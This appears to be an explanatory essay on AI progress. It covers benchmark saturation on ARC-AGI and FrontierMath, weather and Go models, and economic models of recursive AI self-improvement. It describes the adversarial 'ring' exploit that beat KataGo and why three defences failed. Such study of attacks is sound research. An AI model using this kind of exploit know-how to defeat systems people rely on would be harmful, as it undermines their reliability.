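Predicting binding affinity is another new ability. *Boltz-2* attributes its progress to carefully selected training data and better internal representations of the molecules. The developers claim to have overcome the old trade-off between speed and accuracy, but Isomorphic Labs disputes this.

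Progress has therefore slowed most clearly for single proteins, where little room for improvement remained. Elsewhere it has been uneven, and Outeiral's argument explains why some tasks remain hard better than why the whole field should stall. His warning about secrecy may prove more important. In the 2010s, research groups held back their advances until each CASP and repeatedly rediscovered one another's work. The AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 papers included enough detail for outsiders to build their own versions within a year or so. Isomorphic Labs has not published that much detail about IsoDDE, so other groups will have to find its improvements themselves.

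## How long have limitations lasted in other kinds of AI?

On several of the hardest tests for general-purpose AI models, the best score has risen from near zero to near perfect in less than two years. Specialised systems have a more mixed record. AI weather models overtook conventional forecasts on most measures, but in one test, one model could not predict storms much stronger than those in its training data. Go programs surpassed the best human players a decade ago, but an amateur later beat one of the strongest programs by exploiting a weakness that three different fixes failed to remove.

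### Benchmarks that fell quickly

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems. The people who wrote them, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, each turned a few weeks of research into a question whose answer a computer can check.

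| Benchmark | Launch | Best score at launch | Latest best score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Under 5% | 95.8% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) | 20 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | March 2026 | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | 8 |
| ARC-AGI-3, developer's own settings | March 2026 | – | 100% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) | 8 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 14 |

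The ARC-AGI-2 score and the perfect ARC-AGI-3 score come from *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs both tests. The 81.2 per cent figure is less certain, because it comes from a short news article by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The FrontierMath figures come from an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

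Entrants outside the largest companies also made gains on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in ARC Prize's public competition scored 24 per cent in 2025. Faisal reports that the winner a year later scored 91.25 per cent with open-source code that runs offline.

The original ARC-AGI lasted much longer. François Chollet, who devised the series, published it in 2019, and in 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o still scored only about 5 per cent. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent. Extrapolating from the first five years would not have predicted this jump, just as the slow years at CASP would not have predicted AlphaFold 2.

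### How much the tests changed

Some of the rise in these scores comes from changes to the tests. The largest effect on ARC-AGI-3 came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. Even with its reasoning setting off, Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter.

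News reports often compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though the two figures come from different harnesses, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI had already raised Sol's score to 38.3 per cent by changing two settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet accepts such settings if they are available to every customer and nobody developed them for the benchmark. That seems right for judging what a user can get done, but the standard harness is the better guide to how much the models themselves improved. Scores on it still rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in eight weeks.

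ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule also makes the rise look steeper. The score for each level depends on the square of the ratio of human actions to model actions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the example of a model that needs 100 actions where a human needs ten, and scores 1 per cent. A model that solved every level this inefficiently would score barely higher than one that solved none.

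Early scores on FrontierMath were probably too low because many of its problems contained errors. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, first estimated that 7 per cent of the problems were affected, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In June 2026 it released a new version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrections and seven removals among the 50 problems in Tier 4. If all 19 had the wrong answer on file, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored only 62 per cent on the old set, though some of the errors may have been less serious.

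This matters most when comparing scores from before and after the change. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 per cent on the old problems, and GPT-5.5 about 75 per cent on the new ones, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The corrections may explain part of that jump, but not the later climb to 97.6 per cent, which was entirely on the new set.

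High scores can also come from contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions, or very similar ones, in training. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of those 28 problems and 55 per cent of the 20 that OpenAI could not see. Leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern, though the sample is too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

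SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, is much more exposed to memorisation, because its tasks are real bug fixes from public code that models may have read. GPT-4o scored 33 per cent when OpenAI launched the benchmark in August 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 81 per cent in November 2025. It is hard to say how much of that gain comes from better programming rather than memorisation.

### Weather

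GraphCast, which DeepMind published in 2023, uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict its state six hours ahead, then feeds each prediction back in until it has a ten-day forecast. It learned from about four decades of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that uses a physical model to fill the gaps between observations. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) reports that GraphCast was more accurate than the leading conventional system on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures.

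GraphCast gave only one forecast, which tended to blur at longer range. Its training penalised large errors heavily, so an average of the possible outcomes scored better than a sharp forecast that might be wrong. DeepMind's successor, GenCast, removed that limitation about a year later, in December 2024. It uses a diffusion model to generate many possible forecasts, which show how likely each outcome is. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price et al., 2024) reports that GenCast beat the leading conventional ensemble on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures.

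AlphaFold 2 had a similar limitation because it predicted a single static structure, and BioEmu's developers also turned to a diffusion model to address it. Weather forecasters find out every day what happened, so they can check whether it rains about a third of the time when they predict a one-in-three chance. But protein predictions are harder to check this way because few experiments measure how long a protein spends in each shape.

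Forecasters have far less evidence about the most extreme weather. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether an AI model can learn about the strongest storms from weaker ones. They trained versions of NVIDIA's FourCastNet on data with and without Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, then tested them on Category 5 storms. The version trained without the strong cyclones could not forecast these storms accurately. It forecast global weather about as accurately as the full version, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

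The model did better when the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, because it could apply some of what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. It needed examples of strong storms, but they didn't have to come from the same basin.

FourCastNet is not a descendant of GraphCast, and results from one model may not apply to the others. But *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2025), reports a related weakness in GraphCast and two other AI models. The conventional system was better at forecasting record heat, cold and wind, and the AI models' errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record.

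### Go

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. It had learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, learned only by playing against itself, and won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. MuZero, first described in 2019, was not given the rules to plan with, so it learned to predict the consequences of its moves. It played Go at least as well as AlphaZero.

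Each program removed something the previous one had depended on, but the method left a weakness that nobody noticed for years. In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman open-source program built on AlphaZero's methods (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). Human amateurs could beat their program, yet it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo.

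It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of its groups, then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the research team, learned the trick and, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

Tseng and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*. KataGo's developers had already added positions from the attack to its training. The researchers trained another version through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and built a third with a different kind of neural network. Some defences worked against the known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91, 81 and 78 per cent of games against the three programs. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring.

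These tests did not include AlphaGo or MuZero, which DeepMind has never released, so it is unknown whether they share the weakness. However, the repairs failed even though Go offers unusually favourable conditions. Its rules are fixed, and a program can play as many practice games as its developers can pay for.

### Why the record flatters successors

The benchmarks in the table are a biased sample of what AI cannot do. Their designers needed answers that a computer could mark, which leaves out most work where nobody agrees on the right answer. They also wanted tests slightly too hard for current models. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions launched in January 2025, included only questions that leading models had failed. Scores on such a test start low by design, and even a modest improvement in the models can produce a large early rise.

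Limitations look short-lived in these tests partly because people choose to test ones that might soon disappear. A limitation that nobody can measure does not appear in the record. For example, CASP has barely tested predictions of conformational ensembles because it lacks measurements to compare them with.

A score can also rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this with its result on Witness, a private set of similar games built by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 only tied with two other models, and its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in another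 that combined rules in a less familiar way.

Ning thinks this pattern fits a model trained on similar games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, but Witness cannot show what data the company used. ARC Prize warns that the games have a narrow format and fixed goals, unlike most real-world problems.

Sometimes the weakness does disappear, but later than the score suggests. Earlier GPT-5 models solved two Tier 4 problems written by the mathematician Jay Pantone. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, their solutions were valid, but both used numerical shortcuts that he had not intended. When Astra solved the last unsolved problem in Tier 4, which Pantone also wrote, he found its approach quite close to his own.

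Failures also get less attention than successes. When OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten major open problems, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried others without success. His remark, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, doesn't give the number of problems OpenAI tried, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

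Adamczewski and Bloom avoid this problem in *FrontierMath Erdős* by fixing the list in advance. They chose 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and allowed each model $300 per problem. Astra solved two, or 3 per cent. This test may instead understate what AI can do, because Bloom selected the problems partly for difficulty and from those still open in August 2026, after AI systems had solved several others.

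Selective reporting can even make a new model look like a bigger advance than it is. After another OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Erdős, a mathematician got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* argues that such announcements need controls that test whether older models could have done the same. Knowing the conjecture was false may have made the second attempt easier, but without a control, nobody can tell when the limitation disappeared.

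### The sceptics' record

Predictions that AI would remain stuck have often been wrong too. When FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might take several years to solve its hardest problems, then those in Tier 3. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 87 per cent on Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the later Tier 4 problems for decades, but according to 量子位, models had solved every one within 14 months.

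ARC Prize expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it could win the games in ARC-AGI-3. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human on 96 per cent of levels. In July 2026, the blogger Alberto made a better forecast in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* by extending the line on the chart, which put the benchmark's saturation at the end of the year. With the adapter, saturation took less than two months.

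Lists of specific errors can go out of date fastest. In May 2026, ARC Prize identified three systematic errors in the leading models' play. One was that a model could identify what each action did without working out how the game fitted together. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* illustrates this with the game cd82, in which Opus 4.7 learned to rotate a container and pour paint but never worked out that it had to line them up. By the end of July, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved all six levels of that game, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It did so only with OpenAI's settings, which suggests that part of the apparent flaw in the models' reasoning came from how people had connected them to the test.

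This is good evidence against confident claims that AI will never do something. It is weaker evidence that every limitation will soon be overcome, because people also choose which examples to repeat. A sceptic's "never" that was disproved after six months makes a better story than a doubt that proved correct, such as the one Bouatta and colleagues expressed about RNA in 2021.

### Which limitations last

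People once thought mathematics would probably be among the last fields that AI would transform. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* attributes AI's rapid progress in mathematics partly to answers being right or wrong, which lets models learn from their mistakes. Developers can also produce new exercises easily. The same is true of puzzles and simple games, where a computer can generate a level and check whether the player has won. Limitations in such areas have tended to disappear quickly once models could make any progress on them.

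The strongest storms are different because they are so rare. Forecasters can check a prediction within days, but they cannot create more real Category 5 cyclones to train a model on. They could add simulated ones, but the model would then learn the simulation's errors too. Faster computers or better network designs might help a model learn more from the storms on record, though the FourCastNet results suggest that the training data must include some storms of comparable strength.

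Go shows that easy checking and unlimited practice do not always remove a program's weaknesses. A program that trains by playing against itself rarely faces strange strategies, so it can become superhuman without learning to defend against them. This hardly affects its average results, but it matters a great deal against an opponent who looks for a weakness and exploits it repeatedly. It will also matter wherever people need a system to be reliable in every case.

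AlphaFold 2's original task had much in common with the benchmarks that AI systems mastered quickly. Its developers had plenty of solved structures to train it on and a reliable way to check its predictions, and a high average score was enough to make the program useful.

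## Why might AI that improves AI accelerate, and what could stop it?

Human researchers produced nearly all the progress described so far. If AI systems took over their work, each better system would also be a better researcher, and progress might keep speeding up. Or it might slow down, because researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first.

In one economic model, whether progress accelerates once AI does all the research depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Economists disagree about whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop the acceleration even if r is high.

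### Good's argument and the gap in it

In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes the passage, which amounts to this argument:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would outdo people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
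3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. There would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, points out that Good's argument relies on the fourth step, which Good did not spell out. Even with that step, the conclusion does not follow. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, that successor designs one that is 5 per cent better, and the gain keeps halving. The machines could improve forever without becoming more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

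Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, took up the idea in 2001. Cunningham and colleagues credit him with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" and think he may have coined it. According to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, he applied it to changes that make a system better at improving itself, rather than better at some task. By that standard, a chess program that learns better openings has not improved itself recursively unless it also gets better at learning.

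In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing assumption, which is that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent can always design a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the gains do not dwindle. Chalmers also allowed that something could intervene, such as a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the machines.

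### A model of the feedback loop

Whether the gains keep up is a question about quantities, and the standard way to answer it comes from the economics of innovation. Let S stand for software efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to get the same result. Let R be research input, such as the number of researchers at work. The model is:

growth rate of S = k × R × S^(−1/r)

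Here k is a constant. The last term shrinks as S rises, because ideas get harder to find, and it shrinks more slowly when r is larger. Adding up the research over time makes S proportional to cumulative research effort raised to the power r, so r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles.

With a fixed number of human researchers, R stays the same and growth slows as S rises. AI companies have so far avoided this slowdown by adding staff and computing power every year.

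Now suppose that AI can do all the research. A company with a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many AI researchers each time efficiency doubles, so R is proportional to S. Replacing R with S gives:

growth rate of S = k × S × S^(−1/r) = k × S^(1−1/r)

The constant k changes, but this doesn't affect the result. If r is above 1, the exponent, 1−1/r, is positive and growth speeds up as S rises. If r is exactly 1, S doubles at regular intervals. If r is below 1, AI researchers multiply too slowly to make up for the rising difficulty, so growth slows even though AI does all the work.

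Each doubling takes 2^(1/r−1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes six months. At r = 1.2, each takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, so the three after the first take 5.3, 4.8 and 4.2 months. Infinitely many doublings would take about 55 months in total, or 6/(1−0.89). At r = 0.7, each takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, so the three after the first take 8.1, 10.9 and 14.6 months.

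| Returns to research, r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until S is 64 times higher | Time until S is 4,096 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 7.1 years | 50 years |
| 1 | 1 | 3 years | 6 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.3 years | 3.4 years |

The difference between r = 1 and r = 1.2 is hard to notice early on. After six doublings, the accelerating case is only about eight months ahead of steady growth. An observer with noisy measurements might not be able to tell the two apart for years.

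Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

### How large is r?

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued from existing data that the feedback loop of AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill then made new estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) and explained why they did not fully trust the results.

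They first measured research input by the number of published papers, and compared its growth with the growth of software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90 per cent interval was 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. For the other two fields, the intervals were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

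They then tried a different measure of input, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff numbers grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. Weighting computing at two-thirds and staff at one-third, as Ho and Whitfill suggest, gives an r of about 0.96. Changing the measure of input is therefore enough to move the estimate across the threshold.

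Both measures leave out relevant research. A count of language papers excludes work in other fields, such as the computer vision research that inspired the residual connections language models use heavily. OpenAI's figures omit everything it learned from universities. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies have, so including it would lower the growth of inputs and raise r.

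Two other 2026 papers put r close to 1. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, which gives an r of exactly 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

| Source | Basis of the estimate | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Papers published in three fields | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.38 to 3.21 across the three 90% intervals |
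| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI's staff and computing | About 0.96, calculated from their inputs | – |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Growth of efficiency and research inputs | About 1 | – |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate how fast progress could become if the higher estimates are right. They average the results from the three fields to get an r of about 1.4, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. On these assumptions, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last, and progress is ten times faster within about 17 months. A year of progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks.

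That calculation depends on both r and a separate assumption about how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. The averaged estimate implies that twice as many researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. Tadepalli and Ord both describe models in which doubling the number of researchers can at most double the pace, because people working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. With that limit and the same r, a tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months, which is still very fast.

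The historical data may also overstate r. Chan and colleagues note that software improved while computing power was growing rapidly, and some of the improvements work well only at large scale. If computing power stopped growing, fewer of researchers' ideas might help. On the other hand, most estimates cover only the main training run, and including improvements to the later stages of training and to the tools that models use would raise r.

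Another problem is that the model comes from studies of whole economies, where research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI reaches the level of human experts at today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers on its present chips. Companies now employ thousands of researchers. There is no historical evidence of what happens when a research workforce grows that much. Some work also has to be done in sequence, however many researchers are available.

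### Could computing power hold back research?

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If AI supplies millions of researchers but the number of chips stays the same, most of those researchers might spend their time waiting for their experiments to run. This is the most important objection to an explosion driven by software alone, because it can apply even if r is well above 1.

Economists represent the problem with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. If computing power for experiments, K, and research labour, L, have equal weights, research output is:

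F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how well labour and computing power can replace each other. If ρ is positive, more labour can make up for a lack of computing power without limit, but if it is negative, both are essential.

If K and L both start at 1, output is also 1. When ρ is negative and K stays at 1, adding unlimited AI labour shrinks L^ρ towards zero, so output F approaches 2^(−1/ρ). Output can therefore at most double when ρ = −1, and rise at most 16-fold when ρ = −0.25. Davidson used ρ = −0.2 in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) and got a limit of about 30-fold.

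A limit of 16 times the present pace would rule out growth that speeds up indefinitely, but would still allow a large burst of progress. At that limit, a year of progress at the present pace would take just over three weeks. The pace would then fall as ideas got harder to find. If r is 1.2, software could become about 28 times more efficient before the pace returned to its starting level, compared with about 2.3 times if the limit were 2. The size of the burst therefore depends heavily on the limit, which nobody has measured well.

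Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well computing and researchers can replace each other, using the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If firms respond by buying far more computing per employee, this suggests that one can replace the other.

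They report the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1−ρ). A value above 1 means the two inputs are good substitutes, and a value below 1 means each limits the usefulness of the other. Their first estimate was 2.58, which would remove the bottleneck.

Their second estimate counted experiments near the size of the largest current models instead of raw computing power. As the models have grown, the cost of such experiments has risen faster than researchers' pay. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Better algorithms would not solve the problem, because they reduce the cost of the experiments and of training the largest models by the same proportion.

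Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also lacked figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. A constant error in that ratio would not affect the result, but a change in the ratio over time could, especially in the second version. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that gives good reason to doubt the ratio, as it suggests that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on final training runs.

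The replies to the objection mostly concern how much a clever researcher can learn from a small experiment. Whitfill and Wu suggest that AI researchers with plenty of time could choose and design their experiments more carefully. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, but add that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

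Another reply is that the ratio of researchers to computing power has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit on progress. Davidson accepts that this counts against a strong bottleneck in the simple model, and thinks users of that model should set ρ above −0.2. He finds the argument less convincing when the scarce input is experiments near the size of the largest models. He seems right to concede this, because if a company's computing power and its models both grow tenfold, it can't run any more of those experiments than before.

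Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case in which ρ is zero, so more labour always helps, but it helps less when computing power stays fixed. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research spending, the effective value of r falls to a third. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then become roughly 0.4 to 0.6, all below the threshold, even though computing power never becomes an absolute limit.

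Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, are more optimistic about the speed-up. They guess that a software intelligence explosion would have about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period. These estimates assume that AI research is fully automated. They also allow for some shortage of computing power, because the model, on the Forethought site, holds computing power for experiments constant.

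Ho and Whitfill think better experiments would help more than further theory. For example, a company could randomly assign computing budgets to teams and compare the improvements they find. However, only a few companies can afford to test whether an idea works on the largest models.

### Training and data

Computing power could also limit how useful a new algorithm is once researchers have found it. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if developers also have more computing power for training. Millions of AI researchers could then find good new designs that nobody had enough chips to use. Past improvements tend to help large models more than small ones, but this may be because developers planned to build large models and looked for ideas that suited them.

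A shortage of data could also limit acceleration. Chan and colleagues say that after 2028, the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, though, models can generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed. AI research partly resembles those fields, because an AI agent can change a program and measure whether it runs faster. Biology depends more on slow and expensive measurements.

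Without an outside check, models that learn from their own output tend to stop improving. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang give the example of Self-Refine, a method in which a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers. Its gains level off after a few rounds. Repeated training on a model's own output can even make later models worse, because rare features of the original data gradually disappear. AlphaFold 2's single round of self-distillation largely avoided this.

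The same paper proposes that sustained self-improvement needs a system that can examine and modify a sufficiently complete description of itself. It draws on the mathematician John von Neumann's argument that machines must exceed a certain complexity to build more complex machines, and that below it they can only build simpler ones. The paper finds no evidence that present language models have such access to themselves. But this threshold applies to a machine that improves itself without outside help. An AI company can keep testing its models against measurements, and its AI agents can study a model's code from outside, as human engineers do.

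### When AI can do only some of the research

In practice, AI takes over some research tasks before others, and a task that still needs people can hold up the rest. The simple model leaves this out because it has AI doing all the research from the start. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

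Many copies of a weak researcher are not equivalent to one strong researcher. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. It is hard to believe that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than he does, but the usual growth model implies that they could.

In Tadepalli's model, the tasks that AI cannot do limit total research output, however many AI workers are available for the rest. Under his baseline assumption about how well one task can substitute for another, the limit is about six times the output of the human staff alone if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90 per cent.

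In this model, growth can explode even if AI never does every task. The share of tasks it can't do has to shrink fast enough, and efficiency has to rise fast enough to supply workers for the tasks it can do. If either happens too slowly, growth eventually slows down.

Tadepalli estimates the returns for capability at 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. He bases this on METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. The estimate for efficiency, 1.07 in the table above, is only just over the threshold. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of simulations that varied all the inputs. It never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

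The model behind the 49 per cent figure leaves out limits on computing power for experiments and for training. Adding either limit could only make an explosion harder to achieve, so the figure is not a forecast. Efficiency was weaker than capability in 80 per cent of simulations, which is a more useful result. Reports of AI systems completing ever longer tasks are mainly evidence about capability, which looks like the less likely obstacle to an explosion.

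Partial automation could also produce a temporary acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI cuts the amount one of them needs by a factor of 100. The total falls by slightly less than half, because the other process needs as much as before. Further improvements to the first process then save almost nothing. Some processes also have a fixed limit. A program that already runs at 50 per cent of a chip's possible speed can become at most twice as fast.

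Over a longer period, revenue from AI could remove some of these limits by paying for more chips and data, which help to produce better models that earn more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could sustain an acceleration even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone. It would be slower than the software loop because a company can install a better program in minutes but has to wait years for a chip factory.

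### How long each generation takes

Every improvement also takes time to feed back into research, because developers have to train the new model, test it and put it to work. Ord calls the time for one full cycle the generation time. The simple growth model has no such delay, which is why it can fit infinitely many doublings into 55 months.

In the worked example with r = 1.2, the doubling time falls to three months after the sixth doubling, about 27 months in. According to Chan and colleagues, training a leading model can take three months or more. To keep accelerating in the same way, developers would have to produce each new generation in less time than they now take to train a single model.

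Ord shows that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the time between generations approaches zero, no matter how much each generation improves on the last. Progress could still be extraordinarily fast. If each generation brought a larger percentage improvement than the one before, growth would be faster than exponential even if the time between generations stayed fixed. Ord criticises economists' models for treating any growth faster than exponential as becoming infinite by a definite date.

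Developers may be able to shorten the delay by improving an existing model with further training instead of starting again, or by finding more efficient ways to train a new one. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how much the delay can be shortened.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. It compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder further progress has become. The effect of a small improvement grows from one generation to the next if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

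The length of a generation limits how fast an improvement's effect can grow. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a generation takes six months, the effect can grow by at most 50% every six months, even with unlimited research effort. The growth can also be temporary, because the reproduction number falls as a line of research runs out of ideas. A new approach might raise it again.

Burtsev's model also shows why fast progress is poor evidence that AI has passed the threshold. A company can improve its AI faster by buying more chips, without strengthening the loop. Slow progress doesn't rule it out either, because a loop that has just passed the threshold may at first add too little to be visible.

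Several companies together might pass the threshold even if none does alone. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.8 from its own work, and improvements at each contribute 0.3 to the other. The combined number is 1.1. Companies learn from one another's papers, products and former employees, so measurements inside one company could miss an acceleration across the industry.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

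Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI had already reached self-sustaining acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their data, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, so each point must increase research effort by about 15 per cent.

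They estimated the actual figure from two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that a more recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, so the loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration.

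Even 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains. Research also needs computing power, so making staff four times as productive makes research less than four times as productive. If staff account for a third of research spending, the same fourfold gain adds only about 3 per cent per point. The loop would then have to be about five times stronger to sustain itself. Ramez Naam, a futurist who doubts that an explosion is near, estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger.

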